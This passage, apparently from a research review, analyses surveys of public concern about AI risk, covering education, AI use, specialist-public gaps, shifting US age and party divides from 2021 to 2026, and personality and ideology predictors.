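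Self-interest theory may explain both. Graduates' work tends to involve writing, analysis and research, which AI is good at, so they may have more to gain and more to lose from it. People without jobs were more likely than workers to tell Ipsos that AI was already harming their line of work. Occupation also seems to affect what people fear. Anthropic found that people in arts and design, followed by educators, were the most worried about people becoming unable to think for themselves.

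### People who use AI

In Anthropic's survey, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who never used it at work. The gap was also 16 points for worry about dependence on AI, at 46% and 62%.

This makes the finding on education more surprising, because graduates use AI more and users worry less. In the Reuters figures, the share of people who use AI regularly is 16 percentage points higher among graduates than among non-graduates. If users are 16 points less likely to worry than non-users, the difference in use alone should make graduates about 2.6 points less likely to worry (0.16 × 16). Instead, they worry as much as other people or more. The 2.6 is only a rough guide because the surveys define use differently, but it suggests that graduates would appear even more worried if compared with non-graduates who use AI equally.

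People who use AI every day may worry less about it for reasons other than their experience with it. About 6% of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home, and this group was less worried about every harm on the list. Nearly two-thirds of them described themselves as early adopters of technology, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic suggests that daily users may have learned to work alongside AI or seen its limitations, but it attributes their lower worry mostly to the outlook of early adopters. People who fear AI may also avoid using it. The nanotechnology study by Kahan and colleagues raised the same problem. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give AI tools to a random half of a group of non-users and see whether their worries changed.

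People's worries about AI may have little to do with their experience, as with the fear of becoming dependent on it. Only about a fifth of those worried about dependence would have felt significant disruption if AI had disappeared the next day, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. People who relied on AI were apparently more comfortable with doing so.

Among people who used AI daily at work and at home, 74% wanted government involvement in AI, compared with 71% of the public, but these users were much less likely to want its development slowed or stopped. The technology acceptance model would predict this pattern.

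Differences in use may also explain part of the gender gap. Women adopt AI tools at a 25% lower rate than men, according to Euronews (2026). In the Italian study, men and women differed more in self-rated knowledge of AI than in anxiety about it.

People who say they know more about AI are less worried about it on some measures but not on others. In the American Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. found almost no relationship between how much people said they knew about AI and how concerned they were (a rank correlation of −0.06), and a curved relationship fitted no better. In Italy, self-rated knowledge correlated with AI anxiety at −0.38. But part of the AI Anxiety Scale is about learning to use AI, which people who know little about it are more likely to find daunting. The American study is better evidence on concern because it asked about harms such as scams and job losses.

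### Specialists and the public

Only ten people in the Clearer Thinking study called themselves experts, too few to show what specialists think. Surveys that sought out specialists have found very large differences between them and the public. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) compares American adults with AI experts, using attitude figures from 2024. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares American adults with staff at Anthropic, where the research took place. Its survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees in August 2026, according to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026).

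| Question | Specialists | US public | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs | 73% | 23% | Stanford HAI |
| AI will mean fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% | Stanford HAI |
| Share of US work hours that generative AI will assist by 2030 | 80% | 10% | Stanford HAI |
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% | Sacher and colleagues |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | Over half | 5% of workers | Sacher and colleagues |

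Specialists clearly expect more from AI, but that doesn't mean they fear it more or less than other people do. A programmer might expect AI to do most of her job by 2030 and look forward to it, while a payroll clerk might expect it to do a quarter of his and dread it. The table's questions are about predictions, and an enthusiast and a pessimist who agreed on how fast AI was improving would answer most of them the same way.

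Sacher and colleagues asked about one kind of harm, unemployment. Among both Anthropic staff and other American workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this relationship was about equally strong in both groups. The groups disagree much more about how capable AI will become than about how a given level of capability would affect jobs. People who expect more unemployment can also expect great benefits. When the researchers put people's answers into an economic model, the median result for American growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

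This is compatible with the Stanford figures, in which experts expected AI to spread faster but were less gloomy about jobs, because Sacher and colleagues compared individuals within each group, while Stanford compared the groups' averages. Experts differ from the public in many ways besides their forecasts. They may earn more from AI's success, and people who thought it would do great harm may have chosen other careers. Anthropic's staff are also unusual among specialists, since they chose to work for a company that expects AI to change the world, and many stand to profit if it does.

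The shortage of women in the field explains very little of this. Fewer than one in four AI professionals are women, Euronews reports. If women rate risk 0.49 points higher than men on a ten-point scale, on average, as Borwein and colleagues found, then cutting the share of women from a half to a quarter would lower a group's average by only about 0.12 points, which is too little to account for a 50-point gap over jobs.

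### How much demographics explain

Among ordinary adults, demographics explain very little of the variation in concern about AI risk. In the Clearer Thinking study, twelve traits explained 8% of it, and even that figure is probably too high. In a sample of 403 people, twelve traits unrelated to concern would explain about 3% of the variation by chance (12 divided by 402). The standard correction for this reduces the 8% to about 5%.

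Only being a woman and being spiritual predicted concern to a significant and more than negligible degree. Education, household income, social class and political leaning did not, although conservatives were slightly less worried about AI increasing inequality (r = −0.22). With so few participants, the study could easily have missed correlations below about 0.10. Errors in measuring concern are a less likely reason for the low figure, because Travis M. averaged each person's answers on sixteen worries. Those answers correlate at 0.48 with one another, which gives the average a reliability of about 0.94 out of 1.

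Rafe and colleagues instead looked for groups of people with similar patterns of answers, using Pew data from August 2024 with a much larger probability sample. Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that everyone belongs to one of several hidden groups and that, within each group, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. Suppose that 30% of people belong to an alarmed group in which 90% are "extremely concerned" about privacy and 90% about jobs, while in the other group only 10% are extremely concerned about each. The share extremely concerned about both would be 0.30 × 0.9² + 0.70 × 0.1² = 25%. If the two worries were unrelated across the whole population, it would be only about 12%. The method uses overlaps like this to estimate which groups most likely produced the answers.

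Rafe and colleagues used nine questions: six on particular worries, and one each on excitement, trust and regulation. They settled on four groups.

| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer on the six worries | Think regulation has not gone far enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often "not too" or "not at all" concerned | Divided |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" | 44% |
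| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" | 65% |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" | 67% |

"AI Ambivalent" is an odd name for the least worried group, 44% of whom were more excited than concerned. The table suggests that Americans mostly range from less worried to more worried, since three of the groups correspond to neighbouring answers on the same scale, although Rafe and colleagues argue that the groups differ in kind. The researchers also chose the number of groups partly by judgement. The fit kept improving up to seven groups, but they rejected five because the smallest group would have contained only 1.5% of the sample. People who were extremely concerned were hardly more likely to want stricter regulation than those who were very concerned.

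Gender was the strongest predictor of belonging to the least worried group, the AI Ambivalent. Men's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists were 1.96 times women's. Given the group sizes, that means roughly 33 AI Ambivalent men for every 100 male Concerned Pragmatists, compared with 17 for every 100 among women. But men were not significantly less likely than women to be in the Extreme Alarm group. At least in 2024, the gender gap in concern came largely from a minority of unworried men, which comparing the average concern of men and women would not reveal.

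Income had a small association with group membership. People in the highest of nine income brackets had about two-thirds the odds of those in the lowest of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists, but income wasn't clearly associated with being in the Extreme Alarm group. Education didn't predict membership of any group. Compared with white Americans, Black Americans had 1.4 times the odds of being in the Extreme Alarm group rather than Concerned Pragmatists, and Hispanic Americans had 1.64 times the odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists. There were also some differences by age and party.

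All these traits together gave a pseudo-R² of 0.025. This statistic measures how much better the traits predict people's groups than the group sizes alone do, from 0 (no better) to 1 (perfectly). It usually comes out lower than an ordinary R², so it isn't directly comparable with the 8% from the Clearer Thinking study, but 0.025 is still very low. Someone who knew a stranger's age, sex, race, income, education, region and politics could guess the stranger's group only slightly better than by choosing "Concerned Pragmatist" every time.

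## Repeated surveys: how age and party gaps changed in the United States

In 2023, older Americans were much more worried about AI than young adults, and Republicans were more worried than Democrats. By 2026 the age gap had almost closed, and on several questions Democrats had become the more worried party. Findings about which groups are more worried can therefore go out of date within two or three years.

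Measuring how age and party gaps change requires surveys that ask comparable samples the same question year after year. Our World in Data notes that such surveys are rare for AI. The most useful series is from Pew, which has asked the same question about concern and excitement since 2021.

### Young adults catch up

The table shows the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

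| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Gap between oldest and youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 12 points |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 16 points |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 19 points |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 20 points |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 9 points |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 4 points |

Concern jumped in every age group between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Since then it has risen another 13 points among under-30s and fallen 2 points among people aged 65 and over, so the gap between them narrowed almost entirely because young people became more concerned. Concern fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, making them the least concerned group. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents, so the remaining 4-point gap between the youngest and oldest groups could easily be due to chance, though the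 26-point rise among under-30s since 2022 is too large for chance to explain.

Only 19% of people under 30 were more excited than concerned about AI in 2022, and that share fell to 11% by 2026. Over the same period, the share who felt both equally fell from about half to a third.

The under-30s of 2026 are also partly different people from the under-30s of 2022, because a third of the group has since turned 30 and been replaced by people who were 14 to 17 in 2022. This turnover can't account for the whole rise. If 29% of those who stayed in the group were still concerned, 107% of the newcomers would have to be concerned to bring the total to 55%, so many young adults must have changed their minds.

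Other repeated questions show a similar change. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about whether AI will improve patients' health. Semafor reports that in a survey by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, and was nearly half among under-30s. By contrast, RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026) cites an Ipsos survey in which younger voters felt more excited than anxious about AI. Perhaps some people are concerned about AI's effect on society but don't feel anxious about it themselves.

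Whether young adults are now more worried than older people depends on the question. In February 2026, 48% of under-30s expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*). Part of that gap exists because 21% of the older group were unsure, compared with 8% of the younger one. In the same survey, between 61% and 65% of every age group said AI was advancing too quickly.

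### Why young adults' concern rose

The usual suggestions are that young adults worry about AI because they fear for their jobs, creativity or relationships. Unfamiliarity does not explain their concern, since they use AI more than older people do.

Worry about jobs is the explanation with the best evidence for young adults' rising concern. The share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, the largest increase of any age group, while their general concern rose from 39% to 55%. Quinnipiac University also found Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs. Young adults have some reason for pessimism, since payroll research cited in *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) found a relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

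Yet people aged 30 to 49 are more worried than young adults about their current jobs. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of a probability sample, 44% of people aged 30 to 49 were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 29% of under-30s. Among people with jobs, the figures were 48% and 33%. When young adults worry about AI and jobs, they may be thinking of the jobs they hope to get, or of the economy their generation will work in.

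The evidence on creativity is weaker because it comes from a single survey, which can't show whether worry about chatbots harming creativity grew as general concern did. Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of under-30s thought chatbots hurt their creativity, compared with 2% of people aged 65 and over. Older people use chatbots much less, but that doesn't fully explain the difference. Among chatbot users, the figures work out at about 30% and 9%.

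Relationships explain less of young adults' concern, since few Americans of any age think chatbots have hurt their own relationships. But earlier Pew research found that adults under 30 largely expect AI to make it harder for people to connect with each other, which again suggests that they worry more about society than about themselves.

Annenberg asked about thirteen areas of life and found the widest age gaps on two that are rarely part of these explanations. The table shows the share of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect on six of these areas over the next ten years.

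| Area | Under 30 | 65 and over | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 67% | 35% | 58% | 37% |
| Household utility costs | 53% | 25% | 45% | 31% |
| Creative arts | 53% | 32% | 49% | 40% |
| Jobs | 69% | 50% | 66% | 50% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 66% | 57% |
| Medical research | 25% | 9% | 17% | 13% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 32 points on the environment and 28 on utility costs, compared with 19 on jobs. Worries about the environment and utility costs probably both have to do with data centres, which use a lot of electricity. Older people were also more often unsure, especially about utility costs. Annenberg asked about each area only once, so the figures don't show whether young adults' worries about the environment have grown with their concern about AI or were already there.

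### The parties change places

Before ChatGPT, conservatives were warier of AI than liberals. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2021, 400 online volunteers rated how comfortable they would be relying on AI. More socially conservative people were less comfortable with AI in medical diagnosis (β = −0.13), in driverless cars (β = −0.19) and in general (β = −0.15), after controlling for age, gender, income and education.

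Conservatives also saw more risk in AI diagnosis (β = 0.14) and driverless cars (β = 0.22). Conservatives and liberals who saw the same level of risk in these uses were about equally comfortable with them. A second sample of 417 people rated their trust in AI for 27 tasks. Conservatives trusted it very slightly less for tasks with serious consequences, such as flying a plane (β = −0.04), but there was no clear difference for tasks such as recommending music.

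These relationships are weak. Conservatism alone explained between 1% and 4% of the differences in comfort. Even for driverless cars, only about 56% of people with above-average conservatism would be less comfortable than average, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

The researchers attributed the pattern to conservatives' greater sensitivity to threat and uncertainty. Such a trait should change slowly, so the party gap should have lasted.

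According to Tech Brew (2025), Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys. That gap had disappeared by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats gave that answer, as Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The Democratic figure had risen from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and then to 51%, while the Republican figure had fallen 9 points since 2023.

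Pew's report on its June 2026 survey breaks the answers down by age but not by party, so the 2025 tie is the latest party comparison on the original wording. Most of the newer evidence, from other questions, has Democrats more worried:

- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026.
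- YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a rise in that worry among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives it barely moved, from 45% to 44%.
- Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt that American companies will develop AI responsibly. The parties had been level in 2024.

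The next table shows these alongside Pew's original question and Annenberg's question about AI's overall effect on the United States. YouGov's extinction figures compare conservatives with liberals, and the other figures compare Republicans with Democrats.

| Answer | Earlier survey: right / left | Later survey: right / left | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 59% / 46% (2023) | 50% / 51% (June 2025) | Anderson and Bishop |
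| Little or no confidence in AI companies | 60% / 59% (2024) | 53% / 65% (February 2026) | Pew Research Center |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% / 42% (2023) | 44% / 61% (September 2026) | YouGov |
| Negative effect on the US | 38% / 45% (February–March 2026) | 36% / 41% (June–July 2026) | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Risks very serious | Not available | 29% / 53% (September 2026) | YouGov |

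The first and last rows can't be compared directly, so they don't show that a 1-point gap grew to 24 points in fifteen months. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, while YouGov asks only about risk. The YouGov figure also counts only the strongest answer, and YouGov's respondents come from an opt-in panel.

The three rows that cover the same question over two years or more are better evidence of change, and in all of them the left became more worried relative to the right. The size of the current party gap is much less certain. Annenberg found a gap of only 5 points in the summer of 2026, and the Ipsos data that RealClearPolling cites showed that the parties held largely the same views early that year.

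Republicans and Democrats have also moved apart in their opinions of particular companies. In the Axios Harris poll, which scores the reputations of well-known brands, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, Axios reports. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. A company's reputation depends on more than the safety of its AI, so these scores are only indirect evidence about concern about AI risk.

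### Why the parties changed places

One explanation is that voters were responding to President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025 and has embraced AI. Republicans would then have become less worried because their leader was enthusiastic, and Democrats more worried because they distrust him.

The reputation scores offer a rough test of this. Anthropic's score differs by only 1 point between the parties, although every AI company should have fallen in Democrats' estimation if they had simply turned against AI. Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The small gap is what we would expect if people judge AI companies partly by whose side they seem to be on, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Democrats liked what Anthropic did.

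The timing is only roughly consistent with party cues. Between 2024 and 2026, partisan gaps opened in confidence in AI companies, and there was a much larger partisan reversal in confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. But most of the rise in Democratic concern on Pew's original question, from 31% to 46%, came between 2021 and 2023, under a Democratic president, when concern was also rising among Republicans. The change after 2023 is the one that needs explaining, and some of it may have happened before Trump took office.

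Before 2025, voters may not have had much of a party cue to follow. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of officials in 2022 and 2023 in which Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about AI policy than about what AI would do.

A second possible explanation, that the parties gained and lost supporters while few people changed their minds, would require an implausible amount of movement. Republican concern would fall if worried people left the party and unworried people joined. But if 70% of those leaving were concerned about AI, compared with 40% of those joining, the party would have to replace 30% of its supporters to lower concern by 9 points. Parties rarely change that much in two years.

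Age differences between the parties don't explain much either. Axios suggests that Democrats look more worried partly because young voters lean left. But if under-30s made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, the 13-point rise in young adults' concern since 2023 would have raised Democratic concern by only 1.3 points more than Republican concern.

The parties also differ in education and work, but these differences explain AI use better than they explain concern about AI. Bloom and Makridis found that 27.8% of Democratic workers and 22.5% of Republican workers used AI at least weekly in late 2025, and that the gap vanished after they controlled for education, industry and occupation. People who use AI tend to worry less about it, so Democrats' higher use should make them less worried than Republicans.

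Democrats don't seem to think their own jobs are in much more danger than Republicans think theirs are. Bloom and Makridis found that 14.1% of Democrats and 13.1% of Republicans thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years. Yet in Annenberg's survey, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans were worried about losing work to AI. Annenberg's question included reduced hours, so the two surveys aren't strictly comparable, but Democrats may worry more about a risk that both parties consider about equally likely.

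Perhaps the parties worry about different things, and recent news has been mostly about the things that worry Democrats. The Annenberg data give this some support, as the party gap was widest on the environment, at 21 points, and narrowest on medical research, at 4. The small political gap over inequality in the Clearer Thinking study also fits this explanation.

But Democrats were more negative than Republicans in all thirteen of Annenberg's areas, including children's safety and competition with China, where one might expect Republicans to worry at least as much. The list may have missed some Republican worries. It left out political bias, for example, and Bloom and Makridis cite research in which Americans in both parties thought popular AI systems leaned left.

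Democrats and Republicans sometimes react to news about AI in similar ways. Between early spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans.

Party cues seem the most likely of the three explanations for the change after 2023, but the evidence is circumstantial. Cultural cognition theory could explain the parties' later positions, because in that theory egalitarians distrust big business, and AI now looks like big business. It is harder to explain with this theory why conservatives were more worried in 2021, unless most people had not yet connected AI with business.

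### What following the same people could show

Repeated surveys of different people show how much a group's average has changed, but not which people changed. If concern among a party's supporters drops from 59% to 50%, nine in every hundred may have stopped being concerned, or 25 may have stopped while 16 others became concerned. It is also possible that nobody changed their mind, but the people who support the party changed. Pew's respondents belong to a standing panel, so some of them may have answered in several years, but its published trends compare whole samples.

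A panel study, which interviews the same people more than once, can distinguish between these possibilities. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both February–March and June–July 2026. Their opposition to local data centres rose by an average of 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). Comparing the two full samples as if they were separate groups gave a similar rise of 11.8 points, but with a wider interval (6.9 to 16.6). Measuring each person's change is more precise because lasting differences between people cancel out.

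Over the same four months, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country only fell from 42% to 40%. But people's answers in the two interviews correlated at only 0.64, so many people must have given a different answer the second time. Some had probably changed their minds, while others may have had no firm opinion and answered slightly differently each time. A third interview would help to separate the two, because the correlation falls as the gap between interviews grows if people are changing their minds, but stays about the same if their answers only vary at random.

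Annenberg's figures by AI use may partly reflect people moving between groups, rather than experience with AI, or lack of it, changing their views. The share expecting a negative effect rose from 46% to 54% among people who had not used AI in the past month and fell from 34% to 29% among heavy users. But the share of adults who had not used AI also rose, from 16% to 21%, and the share who were heavy users fell. Some people who had become more negative about AI may have stopped using it, which would raise the negative share among non-users and lower it among heavy users even if nobody else changed their mind. The groups are also small enough for chance to explain part of the difference.

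To find out why the parties changed places on concern about AI, researchers would need a panel that began before 2025 and recorded both party and concern at each interview. If party cues were responsible, people who remained Republican should have become less worried after their leaders embraced AI. If the parties had exchanged supporters, people's worries should have stayed the same while their party changed. If the cause was news about particular harms, the people who already cared most about those harms should have changed their level of concern first, whatever their party. Slothuus and Bisgaard's Danish study was a panel of this kind.

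Even a panel like that wouldn't show the cause, since other things change around the same time as the president, including how good AI is. Panels also lose people, and those who drop out may differ from those who stay. Annenberg kept 93% of its respondents over four months, but a study lasting several years would lose many more. It would also need to recruit people as they turned 18, or it would miss some of the young adults whose concern has risen most.

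## Psychological questionnaires: personality, distrust and ideology

Demographics and party leave most of the variation in concern about AI unexplained, so psychologists have also studied personality and outlook. Some traits correlate with liking or disliking AI, but most explain little, and some correlate with liking it in one sample and disliking it in another. Distrust probably matters more than personality, though few studies have compared the two directly.

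### What the questionnaires measure

Personality questionnaires ask people how well a series of statements describes them, while questionnaires on ideology ask how far they agree with claims about society. Studies of AI mostly use these measures:

- The Big Five are openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (diligence and care), extraversion (sociability and talkativeness), agreeableness (warmth, cooperation and trust in others) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood).
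- The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation), psychopathy (callous, impulsive thrill-seeking) and narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement).
- Conspiracy mentality is a general readiness to believe that hidden groups control events.
- Need for cognition is how much someone enjoys thinking hard.
- Locus of control is internal in people who believe that their own actions decide what happens to them, and external in people who credit luck or powerful others.
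- Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for social order, tradition and deference to authority.
- Social dominance orientation is a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others.

### Eleven predictors in one American sample

Stein and colleagues (2024) tested eleven predictors at once. They recruited 353 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 55, mostly for answering too quickly. The remaining 298 had completed questionnaires on the Big Five, the Dark Triad and conspiracy mentality, as well as the ATTARI-12, on which a higher score means a more favourable attitude to AI.

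The researchers entered the predictors into a regression in four steps to see how much each set explained beyond the sets before it. Age and gender explained 2% of the variance, which could be due to chance. The Big Five added 8 percentage points and the Dark Triad less than 1. Conspiracy mentality, entered last, added 4, for a total of 14% after rounding.

In the final regression, agreeable people were more favourable to AI (β = 0.27), while people with a stronger conspiracy mentality (β = −0.22) and older people (β = −0.17) were less favourable. Attitudes had a standard deviation of 0.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, so someone one standard deviation more agreeable than an otherwise similar person scored about 0.2 points higher. Openness had a coefficient of 0.11, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Gender, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and the Dark Triad did not reliably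 predict attitudes. Three of the eleven preregistered predictions held.

The Dark Triad may have added so little because it overlaps with agreeableness. Psychopathy correlated weakly with attitudes to AI (−0.12) but more strongly with agreeableness (−0.50), so the regression had already accounted for most of its relationship with those attitudes through agreeableness. Conspiracy mentality, by contrast, had a regression coefficient equal to its simple correlation with attitudes (−0.22), which suggests that the other traits account for almost none of that relationship.

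Someone can score high on conspiracy mentality without believing anything outlandish. A sensible person could easily agree with one of the questionnaire's five statements, that many important things happen which the public never hears about.

### What 14% is worth

Guessing the average ATTARI-12 score, 3.60, for everyone in this sample gives a typical error of 0.81 points on the five-point scale. Using each person's answers to more than seventy questions, covering age, gender and all nine traits, reduces the typical error to 0.81 × √(1 − 0.14) = 0.75 points.

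If the scores follow a bell curve, using the eleven predictors to guess whether a person is above or below average would give the right answer about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss. Even this overstates their accuracy, because the regression was fitted to these same people. The standard correction for the number of predictors lowers the variance explained from 14% to about 11%.

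### Which traits replicate

Agreeableness has predicted attitudes toward AI fairly well in later studies. Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, surveyed 316 people in Britain and 323 Arab participants, and agreeable people had more favourable attitudes in both groups. People with an internal locus of control or a high need for cognition were also more accepting of AI. The researchers varied whether users could choose an alternative to the AI systems described and how widely other people had accepted them, but this made little difference. Personality had a weaker influence than the researchers expected.

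*What Does the Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence Depend On?* (Talik, 2025) found no relationship between agreeableness and attitudes towards AI in an online survey of 922 Polish adults in December 2023. Neuroticism was the only Big Five trait that correlated with attitudes (−0.11). All the significant predictors together, including gender and education, explained 10% of the variance in attitudes.

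Measurement noise can't explain why the correlation with agreeableness was weaker in Talik's Polish study than in the American one. Talik measured each trait with just two questions, and noisy measures make correlations look weaker than they are. But going by the reliabilities that the two studies report, a relationship as strong as the American one should have produced a correlation of about 0.16 in Poland, even if the agreeableness questions were the least reliable of the five pairs. The actual correlation was −0.03.

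The table compares the correlations in these American and Polish studies with those in *GAAIS-J*, which tested a Japanese translation of the GAAIS, and in *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, a survey of 253 students in China. The Japanese and Chinese figures are for positive attitudes only.

| Trait | United States | Poland | Japan | China (medical students) | Simple average |
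|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

The last column is a crude substitute for a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), since there does not seem to be one on personality and attitudes to AI. The nearest, by Robert and others, covers 26 studies of personality and acceptance of robots. It found a positive relationship overall but large differences between traits and between world regions. *From Tools to Agents* pools 287 results from over 119,000 people, but it covers acceptance of AI as a tool or as an agent, not personality.

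Openness has the highest average correlation, 0.22, which would still explain only about 5% of the differences between people (0.22²). The correlation is positive in all four samples, as we would expect since open people like new things, but it ranges from almost zero to 0.37.

Neuroticism looks weak in the table partly because most of the results there measure enthusiasm for AI. *Self-determination and attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Bergdahl, Latikka and colleagues, 2023) found that neurotic people in a Finnish survey scored higher on negative attitudes but no lower on positive ones. Among the Chinese medical students, neuroticism also hardly correlated with enthusiasm (−0.04), but neurotic students were less tolerant of AI's faults (−0.26). Rahman and colleagues linked neuroticism to greater fear, and *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* linked it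 to worry about data privacy among another group of Chinese students.

Fear and acceptance had different predictors here, which is further evidence that they are separate dimensions. This may also explain why neuroticism did not predict attitudes in the American study, which combined the two in a single score. The Japanese results fit less well, because neuroticism was associated with both more fear and less enthusiasm.

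### Where traits change sign

Studies disagree on whether extraverts view AI more or less favourably than introverts do. In Britain, Schepman and Rodway found that introverts had more favourable attitudes overall, and *Who Likes Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) reports that extraverts among 1,530 South Korean adults had more negative emotions about AI. But Przyborowska's *Big Five personality traits, attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* found that extraverts were more positive in a survey of 429 language students. In the Finnish survey, extraverts are slightly less positive about AI in the regression but more positive in the table of correlations, so one of the two may have its labels swapped.

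Schepman and Rodway point out that extraverts tend to like technologies that bring them into contact with people, and that introverts may prefer ones that let them avoid it, such as self-service check-outs. Some people, such as language students, may think of AI as something to talk to, and others as a replacement for the cashier. If so, whether extraverts or introverts are more positive about AI will depend on which kind they have in mind when they answer.

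Conscientiousness is an equally unreliable predictor. Conscientious people were more positive about AI in Japan and more forgiving of its faults in Britain, but among the Chinese medical students, the more conscientious were less positive. Stein and colleagues report that conscientious people in the South Korean study had more negative emotions about AI but also expected it to work better. Conscientious people may value AI as a tool that helps them get things done, but dislike it when its mistakes are hard to check.

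Some correlations may differ in sign between studies because of how the questionnaires were scored. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* reports that agreeable students were more negative about AI, contrary to nearly all the other evidence. Some scales, such as the GAAIS, reverse-score their negative items so that a high score means a less negative attitude, and a reader could easily mistake such a result for its opposite.

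### Authoritarianism and social dominance

There is less evidence on ideology, and it is harder to interpret. Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, studied attitudes to AI and to ChatGPT among 472 Serbian adults, 72% of them women. According to the paper's summary, authoritarianism and social dominance orientation were associated with more negative attitudes among men and more positive ones among women, but the detailed results only partly support this.

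Men who scored higher on authoritarianism were less positive about AI (β = −0.21) and more inclined to think that ChatGPT harms people's thinking (β = 0.32). Among women, authoritarianism was barely related to how positive they were about AI (β = −0.04), but those who scored higher were more likely to see ChatGPT as a danger to humanity (β = 0.13).

Social dominance orientation fits the summary better. Women who scored higher on it were more positive about AI (β = 0.16) and less worried that ChatGPT harms thinking (β = −0.11), whereas men who scored higher were more worried (β = 0.22). The researchers did not test whether the differences between men and women were significant. A rough calculation from their p-values suggests that the difference in worry about ChatGPT, considered on its own, is too large to be chance, but the difference in positive attitudes between authoritarian men and women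 could well be chance.

Neither result is strong evidence. The social dominance scale had three questions, and the answers correlated with one another at only 0.15 on average, so it is unclear what the scale measured. The researchers' first statistical model also fitted the data poorly. They improved the fit partly by removing non-significant relationships, which tends to make the remaining ones look stronger than they are.

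A second study compared 117 Serbs with 112 Germans. In Germany, authoritarian people were more negative about AI (β = 0.25) but also more likely to see ChatGPT as a useful learning tool (β = 0.22). In Serbia, authoritarianism was not a significant predictor in the final model.

Authoritarians may judge AI by its purpose. Jovančević and colleagues cite earlier research in which authoritarianism correlated strongly with support for AI in surveillance but only weakly with support for self-driving vehicles. People who want order would presumably welcome a camera that recognises criminals more than a chatbot that discusses any topic with anyone.

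### Psychological needs

Self-determination theory holds that people need autonomy (control over their own actions), competence (a sense that they can do things well) and relatedness (connection with others). Bergdahl and colleagues tested whether people for whom these needs were better met viewed AI more positively. In October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, they surveyed 8,806 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland.

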